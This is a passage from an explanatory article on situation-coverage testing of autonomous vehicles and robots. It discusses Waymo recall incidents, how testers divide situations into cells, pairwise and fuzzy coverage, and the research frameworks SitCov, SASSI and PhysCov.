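One useful axis would be whether a closure is marked by a sign on the ramp, cones, or police cars. In the autumn, a Waymo tried to pass a rolling roadblock, a manoeuvre Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. Police cars with flashing lights zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan was confused by the first one he met, but slowed down and stayed behind it. His account doesn't establish whether Waymo had designed anything for roadblocks, so the incident isn't evidence for or against the argument.

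A second axis would be whether another hazard is near the closure. If the software ranks hazards, a test with cones on an otherwise empty freeway won't reveal an error in the ranking.

### School buses, an ordinary defect

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, then drove on too early.

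NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had a feature meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no such problem until a software release on 20 August changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way.

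The first known incident was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Engineers found the fault in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

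Waymo's engineers had thought of school buses and built the car to stop for them, so the argument about missing behaviours doesn't help to explain this fault. A change to one component made another malfunction. The standard protection is regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after every change to check that what used to work still does. A test with a stopped school bus, run for long enough to see whether the car stayed stopped, could have caught the fault before the August release. Any sensible list of requirements would have included that test, as would a list of situations.

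The ordinary defect is the only cause on record so far, but that explanation may be incomplete. The NTSB is investigating school-bus incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November into whether the update had worked, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. There could be a second fault, and it could be a failure to design for some situation. In the incident that prompted NHTSA's original investigation, the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and passed in front of it, rather than approaching it from behind or head-on.

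### The benefit of hindsight

These axes are much easier to name now than they were before the failures. A tester making a list in early 2018 could have varied a pedestrian's height, clothing, speed, umbrella, dog or shopping trolley, and had no special reason to pick a bicycle, which became the obvious choice after the crash. These cases can't show that a team using situation coverage would have tested a bicycle, and it would be unfair to conclude that any competent team would have.

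Hindsight also makes it easy to describe any failure as an omission. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, could be described as a missing behaviour for a "stopped school bus that appears to be waiting for us". If every failure counts, the argument explains nothing, so a fairer test is whether the engineers had already decided what the vehicle should do in that circumstance. They had done so for a school bus with its stop arm out, so by this test that fault was not an omission. For the power cut, they had decided what one car should do at one dark junction, but apparently not what the fleet should do when a third of the city lost power.

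### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These examples prove that some failures come from missing behaviour, but they don't show what share do. They were chosen because they seemed likely to bear on the argument and had records detailed enough to check. If a fleet had 1,000 failures, somebody looking for two good examples of missing behaviour would find them whether there were 50 or 500.

Public records are also a skewed sample. A failure usually gets into them because it hurt someone, blocked traffic or broke the law. If a car has no behaviour for a circumstance but never meets it, or gets through it by luck, there may be nothing to report.

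Even when a failure is on record, it can be impossible to tell whether the design left out the situation or had a rule for it that failed. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) leaves the cause of the defect blank. The cars may have had no rule to stop for deep water on faster roads, or they may have had one that failed. Another empty Waymo had already ended up in high water on 4 April, according to Traffic Technology Today.

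Waymo's interim remedy also doesn't show whether the cars failed to stop because of an omission or a bug, since it works equally well in either case. The company used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its 3,791 cars could drive, so that they were less likely to encounter a flooded fast road. This in effect narrowed the cars' operational design domain, which can make sense for safety.

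Calculating a rate also requires a count of how often the cars met the situation. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals is a rare example of such a count, but the company did not say how many of those crossings involved a long delay, so the rate of long delays can't be calculated. There were 11 incidents involving closed lanes in the autumn, but there is no count of how many closed lanes the cars handled properly.

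A better study would take every failure of one fleet over a fixed period and sort them by rules written in advance, with "cause unknown" as one of the categories. Glass did something similar, if less strict, with the 200 aircraft software errors he studied. To test the argument about coverage, the researchers would also need to know which components the developers had exercised before each failure, as Cline and Werner did for their business software. Waymo's recall filings can show that a behaviour was missing or wrong on the road, but they don't include which components had been exercised or the company's coverage figures when it sent the cars out.

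## How the possible situations are listed and divided

Accident reports suggest useful axes, but only after something has gone wrong. Testers who want to find a dangerous situation before a customer does have to make their list in advance. They choose axes that might matter to the robot, divide each one into a few values, and call each combination of values a cell. With k axes that have n₁, n₂, …, nₖ values, the number of cells is

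n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

The mine drone that Proma and colleagues test is a small example. A University of York account of the project lists five factors that are either present or absent, including darkness, a person nearby and an obstacle in the way. Five such factors give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, few enough to test them all.

Choosing the axes is harder than doing the multiplication. In *Situation hyperspace* (University of York, 2020), Zaid Tahir counts designing the situation space among the most challenging tasks in the approach.

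### Where the axes come from

The ODD is an obvious place to start. A maker who limits a car to two-lane rural roads in daylight has already named two features, road type and light. York researchers also use a fuller description called an operational domain model, which *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* describes as the elements the system may interact with.

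Testers can also take categories from an ontology, a structured catalogue of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. A road ontology might divide junctions into T-junctions, crossroads, offset crossroads and roundabouts, which testers can use as the values of an axis. Tahir notes that a situation space needs a stricter structure than the ontologies it draws on, because a program has to navigate it and select situations that could really happen.

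Past accidents help testers decide what to include first. Tahir and Alexander concentrated on junctions because, according to one thesis, 30% of road accidents happen there. They tested meetings between two vehicles because those cause far more junction accidents than anything else. But autonomous vehicles can have problems that human drivers don't, and records of human crashes won't reveal them. For example, no such record would have suggested testing what happens when hundreds of autonomous cars ask their operating company for permission to cross a dark junction.

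Convenience also affects which situations are included. Proma and colleagues accept that the space of situations has no limit, so anyone building one must choose some areas to look at first. They kept their own space small partly to make it easier to program and, according to the University of York account, chose situations that were easier to simulate. This is reasonable for a first version, but a high coverage score on such a space mostly reflects situations that were easy to build.

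### Looking beyond the robot's mission

Hazard analysis, a part of safety analysis, is another source of axes. In 2011, researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory found that its usual methods miss some hazards. They were analysing a design for a robot waiter that would take an order, fetch the drink from the bar and deliver it.

Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) describe in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* how the team went through the robot's tasks with a standard set of guide words, such as "omission", "early" and "late", and asked what would follow if a task failed in each of these ways. For the task "pick up drink", the team came up with an arm that doesn't move, an arm that drives into the table, and a gripper that lets the cup slip.

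Over six sessions, the team found many internal faults, but the only outside things they identified with the guide words were those the job already involved, such as the drinks and the bar. They also found it hard to judge how serious a failure would be without knowing what else was in the room, because a robot waiter that moves too fast might hit a chair or a child.

The analysts had applied their guide words to the robot's design, so they mostly found things that were in it, and component coverage has the same gap.

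Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore separated mission tasks, which the robot performs to do its job, from non-mission tasks, which it performs to cope with its surroundings. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) gives as examples the waiter coping with a hole in the floor, a child who isn't there to order a drink, and a guide dog. The Bristol team suspected that non-mission tasks may make up the great majority of what an autonomous robot must be able to do.

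Their new method, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), starts from the place where the robot will work. Analysts go through three broad categories and write down everything they can think of in each. The examples here come from a trial with a robot that guides elderly people around a care home:

| Category | Subdivisions | Examples from the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else | polished tiles, full-height mirrors, light of a single colour |
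| Obstacles and simple objects | point-like, line-like, surface-like, solid | cables, spilt beads, wheeled suitcases |
| Agents, which move with a purpose | automatic machines, other robots, animals, humans | cleaning robots, guide dogs, people on stretchers, children playing with the robot |

For each entry, the analysts ask how the robot will interact with it, how that could go wrong, what harm could follow and what would prevent it. For example, a wheeled robot might mistake a staircase for a wall, or fail to notice it and fall on somebody. To prevent a fall, the robot could carry a sensor that points at the floor, or the care home could put up a gate.

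A tester can turn the same entries into axes. "Floor surface" might have the values carpet, polished tile and varnished wood, and "who is nearby" might include a slow walker, a guide dog and a child.

The early trials were small. One student wrote the care-home list as a brainstorming exercise, without surveying a care home. A workshop group had less than two hours to try ESHA on the waiter. The researchers struggled to apply it to a search-and-rescue robot because none of them knew enough about search and rescue. ESHA gives people good prompts, but they still need to know the environment they are analysing.

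The categories may also be incomplete. In 2014 the Bristol team argued that they covered everything, since everything in the world is either background or an object. Harper and Caleb-Solly later conceded that the guide words lack "any objective proof of completeness", and began building a formal ontology to support them. Even if the categories were proven complete, an analyst could look under "animals" and not think of a guide dog.

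Alexander and colleagues see potential in ESHA, but doubt that a purely manual method can overcome testers' assumptions about what will be difficult for a robot. For example, an analyst might list polished tiles and guide dogs separately, judge both manageable, and never consider a dog slipping on the tiles in front of the robot. A program that works through combinations would include that situation even if nobody thought it was interesting.

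Cost is another reason to automate. Dogramadzi and colleagues themselves expect that finding all the interactions by hand will become too expensive as robots take on more tasks in more places. Harper and Caleb-Solly use ESHA to specify tests for a driverless vehicle and situation coverage to check how much of the domain the tests have reached.

Software can now also help with the brainstorming. A University of York (2026) news page describes an October preprint in which language models on a laptop propose unusual scenarios for an autonomous system, and a second model criticises each proposal. The models work from the system's requirements and descriptions of the system and its environment. They may well propose scenarios an engineer would not, though those documents could also bias them towards scenarios the engineers already had in mind.

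### Fifteen junctions and four road users

Alexander and colleagues show how to combine axes with a simulated car on a road network. Their simulator allows roads to meet at any angle, so the number of possible maps is practically infinite. They simplify by letting the roads at a junction run only north, east, south or west. Each direction either has a road or doesn't, which gives 2⁴ = 16 patterns. One of these has no roads at all, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes:

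- four dead ends, with a road in one direction
- two straight roads and four bends, with roads in two directions
- four T-junctions, with roads in three
- one crossroads, with roads in all four.

The simplification loses some detail, because two roads that leave a junction at nearly the same angle may both round to "north" and become a single road. For real use, Alexander and colleagues would want at least eight directions, and perhaps 16 to capture the hairpins on country lanes. The same formula gives 255 shapes for eight directions and 65,535 for 16.

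The other axis is the type of road user the car meets, with four values: car, bicycle, lorry and pedestrian. The car has to interact with the other road user, for example by changing course to avoid a collision, rather than just be on the same map.

The testers could require the car to meet every junction shape and every type of road user, without saying which should occur together. That makes 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. As few as 15 encounters can cover them all, because each encounter includes one junction shape and one type of road user. But the car might then meet its only lorry on a straight road and never meet one at a crossroads. Alexander and colleagues think this version is probably not very useful.

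The stricter requirement is for the car to meet every type of road user at every junction shape. Each combination, such as a lorry at a crossroads, has its own box. That makes 15 × 4 = 60 boxes, so a tester needs at least 60 encounters.

Even this can miss the dangerous case. Suppose the car's software ignores the length of other vehicles and the space they need to turn. Where traffic drives on the left, a lorry approaches a junction from the north and turns left, while the car approaches from the east and turns right. The car times its turn to match the lorry's. But the lorry takes longer to clear the junction than the software predicts, and its back wheels are likely to swing out, so the car may hit it or have to swerve.

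The box for a lorry at that junction doesn't specify where either vehicle comes from or where it is going. If the lorry drives straight on, the car passes safely and the tester ticks the box. Alexander and colleagues note that a tester "could tick all sixty boxes without running suitable cases."

The natural remedy is to add the directions as axes. At a crossroads, a vehicle can enter by any of four roads and leave by any of the other three, so it has 12 routes. Two vehicles have 12 × 12 = 144 combinations of routes, so the single box "lorry at a crossroads" becomes 144 boxes. Only four of them contain the dangerous pair of turns, one for each rotation. Even in those four, the fault may appear only at certain speeds and timings, or in a junction of a certain size.

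The 60 boxes are still useful because testers must put a lorry at every kind of junction to cover them, which is one of the steps needed to find the fault. A tester who sees the car hesitate near a turning lorry may also look more closely.

### Twenty million cells

Tahir and Alexander's 2021 framework, SitCov, shows how quickly a more realistic space grows. It tests a simulated car that meets one other vehicle at a single T-junction. The two vehicles' starting points and destinations give 12 possible encounters. The framework also varies eight features of the environment, each with six values: road friction, fog density, fog distance, rain, standing water, cloud, wind and wetness.

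The eight features alone give 6⁸ = 1,679,616 combinations. With 12 encounters for each, the total is

6⁸ × 12 = 20,155,392 cells.

This is for one junction shape and two vehicles, with no pedestrians or bicycles.

Tahir and Alexander ran 100 simulations in about two and a half hours on one desktop computer. At that rate, running one simulation in every cell would take about 57 years. A thousand such computers could finish in three weeks, which may be feasible for a company with a large budget. But adding two more features with six values each would multiply the work by 36, and the thousand computers would then need about two years.

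Some cells may be impossible or pointless. For example, rain and wetness are separate features, so the total includes heavy rain on a barely wet road. Testers can remove such combinations, but they need to be careful, because a covered stretch of road can stay dry in a downpour. A car coming out from under a bridge may have to deal with that contrast.

Alexander and colleagues want a coverage criterion to be tractable, which can mean two things:

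- Testers can calculate a score. They can't do this for the share of all paths through a program with loops, because the number of paths is infinite. Nor can they do it for the share of a system's faults that the tests have triggered, because nobody knows how many faults there are.
- Testers can realistically reach 100%. Some criteria fail here even though the score is easy to calculate. With a limit on the number of junctions, "every possible road map" is one of these.

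A tester can easily calculate a coverage score for the 15 junction shapes, the 60 boxes and SitCov's full space. On a desktop computer, the tester can expect to reach 100% for the junction shapes and the boxes, but not for the full space.

Tahir and Alexander don't try to cover every combination. Their program counts how often it has used each value of each feature and favours the values it has used least. There are 8 × 6 + 12 = 60 such values (unrelated to the 60 boxes), and in principle 12 runs could use them all. This is the same kind of requirement as the 19 boxes and has the same weakness. The tests can include dense fog and every encounter without including dense fog in the encounter where it matters.

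### Pairwise coverage

Between using every value once and testing every cell there is a useful compromise. Pairwise coverage requires that, for any two axes, every value of one appears together with every value of the other in at least one test. (Tahir and Alexander also use the phrase "pairwise testing", but they mean a meeting between two vehicles.)

Take three yes-or-no axes: darkness, a wet road and an obstacle. There are eight cells, but four tests cover every pair:

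| Test | Light | Road | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | no |
| 2 | day | wet | yes |
| 3 | night | dry | yes |
| 4 | night | wet | no |

Test 2 has an obstacle on a wet road, test 3 has an obstacle at night, and test 4 has a wet road at night. But no test combines all three conditions, so a robot that fails only when they occur together would pass every test.

In SitCov's space, the largest axis, encounters, has 12 values and the others have six. Each encounter has to appear with each of the six fog densities, for example, and a single test can cover only one of those 12 × 6 = 72 pairs. So pairwise coverage needs at least 72 tests. The minimum may be somewhat higher, because the same tests also have to cover all the other pairs. Either way, the tests would take a few hours instead of 57 years.

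Pairwise coverage leaves most larger combinations untested. A fault might appear only in one type of encounter, at one fog density and one level of road friction. There are 12 × 6 × 6 = 432 such combinations, and a set of 72 tests can include at most 72 of them, so it misses at least five in six. The same tests cover only about 0.0004% of the cells, so a team could truthfully report either "100% pairwise coverage" or "0.0004% of situations".

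Testers can also require every combination of three factors, which takes at least 432 tests here. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out a general version of the rule, in which testers cover every admissible combination of two or three factors. It applies the rule only to the influential factors, to keep the number of tests down. But somebody then has to decide which factors are influential, and wrongly leaving one out would remove the combinations that depend on it.

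Pairwise coverage makes the most sense if most faults depend on only one or two features. But the car's misjudgement of the turning lorry depends on the type of vehicle, both routes, and probably the timing, which is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

### When two situations count as one

A cell is never really a single situation. "Lorry at a crossroads" includes long and short lorries, fast and slow ones, and every route they might take. When testers tick the box after one run, they assume that the others would have gone the same way. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis. In its strict form, for any two situations s and s′ in the same cell,

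the system fails in s if and only if it fails in s′.

If this held in all 60 cells, one test per cell would reveal every failure in the space. It can be false, as in the lorry example, where the car passes the test when the lorry drives straight on but fails when the lorry turns.

Testers make the same assumption whenever they merge two values. If they ignored compass directions, the 15 junction shapes would shrink to five: dead end, straight road, bend, T-junction and crossroads. Traffic rules don't depend on which way is north, but a car that relies on cameras may do worse at a T-junction where it has to look into a low sun. Smaller cells make the assumption more believable, but there are more of them to test.

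Alexander and colleagues don't expect the hypothesis to be exactly true. They want a reason to believe that it is "at least close to true", and think that a coverage measure without a theory behind it has little value. They suggest three possible grounds for such a theory:

- **Past experience.** Testers can divide the world according to which objects and combinations have caused trouble for similar systems.
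- **An abstract model of the robot.** The Bristol team used one from NASA's Goddard centre, which describes an agent by processes such as perceiving, modelling the world and acting. Testers could put two situations in the same cell if they have the same significance for the model.
- **Systematic refinement of the environment.** Testers start with something very abstract, such as "moving object", and divide it step by step into "animal", "dog" and "guide dog in harness".

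Past experience is the most concrete of these, but it is weakest for autonomous robots, where testers need it most. Alexander and colleagues warn that experience with existing systems may not carry over to these robots, which are neither human drivers nor traditional software.

An abstract model could help with a new kind of robot, but it can have gaps of its own. If it leaves out how well the wheels grip, snow and dry tarmac look equivalent, and the testers face the same problem as with the courier robot.

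Systematic refinement makes it easier to check that nobody has skipped a branch. However, the distinctions that seem natural to people may not be the ones that affect the robot. A vision system might handle every breed of dog correctly and fail on any animal partly behind a chair. Alexander and colleagues don't claim to have a finished theory and expect developers to build one over time for their own systems.

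### Replacing sharp boundaries with fuzzy ones

Dividing a continuous feature into values can separate situations that are nearly the same and group ones that differ. Suppose testers of a mine drone call a tunnel "narrow" up to 3 metres across and "wide" above that. Tunnels of 3.01 and 10 metres then share a cell, while a tunnel of 2.99 metres goes into a different one, although flying through it is almost the same as flying through the 3.01-metre tunnel.

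One response is to keep the boundary and test the system there. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* requires at least one test at the lower and upper boundary of each range, where feasible. For the mine, that would mean flying the drone in a tunnel exactly 3 metres wide.

*Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain* (Proma, Bin Firoz and Paterson, 2026) proposes gradual transitions instead, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The paper uses this logic to build a situation space for a drone in an underground mine and to decide which parts of that space to test first. Salvi, Weiß and colleagues (2022) had earlier applied fuzzy logic to the operational design domains of self-driving cars.

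As an invented example, suppose that a tunnel 2 metres wide or less is fully narrow (1), a tunnel 4 metres wide or more is not narrow at all (0), and the value falls steadily in between. A tunnel 2.5 metres wide is then narrow to degree 0.75. Suppose also that the light there counts as "very low" to degree 0.6, and that an expert has supplied the rule "if the light is very low and the tunnel is narrow, the risk is high". In a common form of fuzzy logic, the rule applies to degree 0.6, the smaller of the two. The program does the same for the other rules and combines the results into a single risk score. If the tunnel were a centimetre wider, the score would barely change.

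According to Proma, Bin Firoz and Paterson, this moves many test cases from high to medium risk, compared with a method that uses non-overlapping categories. They see this as a way to run fewer tests on situations that don't need them while still covering the hazardous ones.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the experts' rules. The right rules save testers effort on cases that barely crossed the threshold, but if the rules are wrong, a dangerous situation may get a medium score. A follow-up study, *Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026), runs only situations with a risk score above 0.7, so it leaves out those with medium scores.

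That cut-off is also a sharp boundary. Two nearly identical tunnels might score 0.69 and 0.71, and the drone would fly through only one of them. The fuzzy method sets the boundary by estimated risk instead of tunnel width, which is probably better, but testers still have to choose its value.

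## How coverage is counted and used to choose the next test

Once testers have divided the situations into cells, they need a rule for when a test has covered one. For example, "lorry at a crossroads" is one of the 60 cells in the example from Alexander and colleagues. A tester could count it as covered if the map contains a lorry and a crossroads, or only after the car has met the lorry at the crossroads. This choice affects both the coverage score and how a program can pick the next test.

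### On the map or at the junction

Alexander and colleagues call these macro and micro coverage. Macro coverage concerns the situation as a whole, so if the map has trees, the test covers trees. Micro coverage concerns the small-scale events of a run, such as following or overtaking another vehicle.

A program can work out what a test covers before the simulation starts (ahead-of-run counting), or it can count only what it measures during the run (in-run counting).

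Testers usually count macro coverage before a run and micro coverage during it, but they can sometimes predict a micro event. If a parked car blocks the lane the robot would naturally take, the robot will very probably have to overtake it, and a tester could count the overtaking as covered in advance. That count would be wrong if the robot took another road.

Counting from the map is easy because the program that made the map has a record of everything on it. Counting during a run needs a detector that recognises a real encounter. Alexander and colleagues suggest counting an interaction when the car has to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule, for example by changing course to keep its distance from a bicycle. They warn that this detector could be difficult to write.

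Coverage counted from the map is also easy to achieve. Before a run, a program can check little more than whether every junction shape has been on a map with every type of road user. One large map with all 15 junction shapes, a car, a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian would cover all 60 combinations before anything moved. The car under test could then drive down an empty street and finish with 100% coverage. If coverage were counted during the run, the car would need 60 separate encounters to reach 100%.

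Even in-run counting accepts some undemanding tests, such as one in which the lorry drives straight on when the dangerous case is a turn. Part of the difficulty is that a situation has no natural end. A test of a requirement can end once it has triggered the requirement and left time to observe the result, and a scenario ends with its script, but Alexander and colleagues see no equally obvious rule for situations. They suggest using other criteria to make each test demanding. Testers might also require ten different runs in each box instead of one.

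In-run counting also has drawbacks. Testers have to run a simulation before they learn whether it covers anything new. The score also depends on how the car behaves. An overly cautious car that stopped well short of every junction would never meet the lorry, and testers would have to work out whether the tests or the car caused the low score.

### Whether a situation includes what happens next

The York papers use "situation" in two senses, which affects how accurate a count made before the run can be. Tahir and Alexander mean only the starting configuration, so the count is exact, because nothing that happens later can change which cell the test belongs to. Under the wider definition that Hawkins and Alexander use, a count made before the run leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure.

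Hawkins and Alexander nevertheless count before the run. Their simulated car has to find a target location on a road map, and their three axes are all distances:

- from the car's starting point to the target
- from the target to the nearest obstacle
- from the target to the junction before it.

A program can calculate all three from the map. But the other cars in this simulator turn at random, so the same map can produce a near miss in one run and an empty road in the next. Both runs belong to the same cell, and whichever comes first marks it as covered.

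Tahir and Alexander reduce this problem with a program that places the other vehicle so that its path conflicts with the car's at one of four collision points in the junction. This makes an encounter likely, but the tick still doesn't record how close the vehicles came.

A coverage percentage means little without its counting rule. "80% of situations" could mean 80% of starting positions or 80% of the encounters on a list, and covering the encounters is much harder.

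### Discarding maps that repeat a cell

Hawkins and Alexander divide each of their three distances into six levels, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. The obvious way to cover them would be to go through the cells one by one and build a map for each. However, it is very difficult to write a program that turns "target far from the start, close to an obstacle and just after a junction" into a working road network. It is much easier to take a finished map and work out which cell it belongs to. So their 2019 test generator makes maps at random and filters them, a technique that hardware testers often use:

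```
repeat 20,000 times:
    make a random map
    work out which of the 216 cells it belongs to
    if the cell is empty:  run the map and mark the cell as covered
    otherwise:             discard the map
```

On average this filled about 170 cells, or roughly 80%, so the generator threw away more than 99% of its maps. That is sensible as long as checking a map takes far less computing time than simulating it. In the same total computing time, a generator that ran every random map ran 218 but filled only 78 cells. It ran more maps because its journeys were shorter on average, while the filtered tests had to include long journeys to cover the high end of the start-to-target axis.

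The filter can't reach a cell that the random generator never produces. A cell that turns up on average once in 20,000 maps has about a 37% chance of still being empty after 20,000 maps, since (1 − 1/20,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.37. About 46 cells stayed empty in a typical trial, and the score doesn't show which were rare and which were impossible. For hard-to-reach cells, Alexander and colleagues suggest evolutionary search, in which a program keeps its most promising attempts, changes them slightly and tries again.

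The 2019 rule also stops after one test per cell, so it relies heavily on the uniformity hypothesis. If the first map in a cell is easy, the generator discards every harder map that follows in that cell.

### Favouring the least-used values

The discard rule would have almost no effect in the SitCov framework, which has about 20 million cells. In 100 random tests, two would hardly ever fall in the same cell, so the program would have nothing to discard and would behave like a random generator.

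Tahir and Alexander therefore count values instead of cells. For each axis, such as rain or the type of encounter, their program does the following:

1. It counts how often it has used each value.
2. It puts the counts through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1.
3. It inverts the shares, so that large ones become small, and rescales them to add up to 1 again.
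4. It draws the next value at random, using the results as weights.

If the n values of an axis have the counts c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the softmax share of value i is

pᵢ = e^cᵢ ÷ (e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ)

where e is about 2.718. Take an axis with three values that the program has used 3 times, once and never. The three exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the shares are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

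Tahir and Alexander don't define "inverted", and it could mean taking the reciprocal, 1/p, or subtracting from one, 1 − p. After rescaling, the weights differ quite a lot:

| Times used | Softmax share | Weight with 1/p | Weight with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

With reciprocals, each extra use divides a value's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others, so a rarely used value soon becomes clearly the most likely choice. With subtraction, no value's weight can exceed 1/(n − 1). For the 12 encounters, that limit is 1/11, or 9.1%, hardly more than the 8.3% of a random draw. Subtraction would therefore make the most-used values less likely to be chosen but do little to raise the chance of choosing a rarely used one. The reciprocal better fits Tahir and Alexander's aim of using all the values about equally often.

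The choice of the next test is partly random, to leave room for exploration. If every axis instead stepped through its values in order, the same 12 combinations would keep repeating.

The rule spreads the runs evenly, so each of the 12 encounters gets about eight runs in 100. A random generator might produce one encounter only once, which would give it a failure rate of either 0% or 100%. Tahir and Alexander reasonably consider their failure rates more reliable for this reason. The rates are still rough, because four crashes in eight runs would be compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 84%.

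But the program balances each axis separately, so the combinations stay uneven. If 100 runs used every encounter and every fog density equally often but paired them at random, roughly a fifth of the 72 pairs would never occur. Those runs could reach at most 100 of the 20 million whole cells, or 0.0005%.

### Searching for danger instead

Tahir and Alexander suggest that later versions could favour the values that have caused the most failures so far. The program would then search for dangerous situations as well as coverage.

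Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, designed their search from the start to find dangerous situations. They simulated a robot arm that carries small metal parts between a workbench and a spot welder, with a human operator nearby. In the factory, a cage separates the arm from the operator, but the simulation replaced the cage with a sensor that stopped the arm when the operator entered its work area.

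From a safety analysis, Lesage and Alexander took five events to watch for. Three were hazards: the arm breaking the speed limit for the area it is in, the arm moving too fast close to something else, and a collision. The other two were unsafe actions, namely moving while the work area is obstructed and stopping before reaching the target position. Each run received a danger score:

score = 10 × (sum over the three hazards) + 1 × (sum over the two unsafe actions)

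Each event contributes a number from 0, if it came nowhere near happening, to 1, if it happened, so the highest possible score is 10 × 3 + 2 = 32.

The search uses the values between 0 and 1 to tell which set-ups come closer to a hazard. For "too fast close to something else", the program rates speed and closeness at every moment, takes the lower of the two ratings, and keeps the highest result from the whole run. If the arm is well over the speed limit (1) but the operator is only fairly close (0.4), the hazard counts as 0.4 and adds four points to the set-up's score. A genetic algorithm, which keeps high-scoring set-ups and alters them slightly, might then try moving the operator closer.

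In practice, the guided searches did little better than the random one. Lesage and Alexander gave each of six searches 1,000 runs, and the random search also triggered all five events and reached the maximum of 32. They attribute this to the set-up, which was so hazardous that only one of the six searches found a safe configuration. The runs still revealed collisions with a stationary arm, which the safety analysis had not linked to any unsafe action, and showed that the arm could reach outside its work area and hit the operator.

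Proma and Alexander object that results like these reveal little about how thorough the testing was. The search followed a measure of safety problems rather than situation coverage, which they say makes it hard to use in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They expect the same problem with any search that rewards bad outcomes.

The objection seems right to me as a point about evidence. A search may find 500 crashes that all happened at wet crossroads at night, and we would then learn almost nothing from it about roundabouts.

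 If it finds no crashes, the roundabouts may be safe, or the search may never have gone near them.

SASSI's own coverage figures illustrate the difference. All six searches scored 100% on "artefact coverage", the share of the five events that the tests triggered, but a perfectly safe robot would score 0% however long engineers tested it. Lesage and Alexander also measured breadth by checking whether the tests had included all four true/false combinations of each pair of conditions, such as "arm moving" and "operator in the work area". The searches reached only about 55% on this measure. Some of the missing combinations were impossible, since the operator can't be at the bench and the welder at once.

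There is still a good case for searching for dangerous situations, because simulations cost money and a team that wants failures to fix gains little from simulating another uneventful drive in good weather. Alexander and colleagues reply that testers don't always know what is difficult for a robot, and that if they could score difficulty perfectly, they would already almost know where all the bugs are.

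*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes two further problems. Most methods that look for critical situations ignore the vehicle's physical limits, so they produce tests it could not pass and reject it unfairly. They also assume that a vehicle which passes a hard test would pass easier ones, which is not generally true of automated driving systems. A car might brake for a lorry at 10 metres but mishandle one at 30, and testing only the hardest cases would miss that fault.

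Situation coverage can also fall as tests become more dangerous. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* describes a simulated car on a straight road with one to five pedestrians, some moving at random and others choosing when to cross. A test counted as interesting, and ended, when a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while a collision was still avoidable. With few pedestrians, those that chose when to cross produced more interesting tests but lower situation coverage, because the tests ended sooner and fewer situations had time to arise. The study also counted which actions the pedestrians took in response to their surroundings, which a list of starting positions leaves out.

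### Categories taken from recorded data

All the rules so far need a list of cells or events before testing starts, but some newer measures get their categories from the vehicle's sensor data.

*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines the sensor readings with a calculation of where the vehicle could physically go from its current state. It ignores everything outside that area and reduces the rest to a simple geometric shape. Tests that produce the same shapes count as equivalent, and a new shape raises the coverage score. In a study of two vehicles in two simulators, this score correlated strongly with the number of crashes the tests found. But larger sets of tests tend to have higher coverage and find more crashes, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the measure picks out good tests.

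*S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) turns sensor data into a scene graph, which records the objects around the vehicle and their relative positions, such as "lorry, ahead, same lane". For simulated cars that relied on cameras, it separated the kinds of input that cause failures better than existing techniques did. Engineers can also read scene graphs to see what a set of tests contains.

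With a prepared list, a lorry carrying half a house counts as new only if somebody put wide loads on the list. With PhysCov, it could count as new because part of the house blocks space that is normally free. Testers still have to choose how to describe a scene, but they don't have to think of every scene in advance.

In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) try both approaches on the same traffic graphs. In one, they match scenes against hand-defined archetypes, such as two vehicles in one lane and a third in the next, and calculate how much of the traffic the archetypes account for. Vehicles that match no archetype may point to a missing one. In the other, a neural network places similar scenes close together, so testers can look for clusters and outliers without archetypes. Outliers are unlabelled, so somebody has to look at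 them to find out what is unusual.

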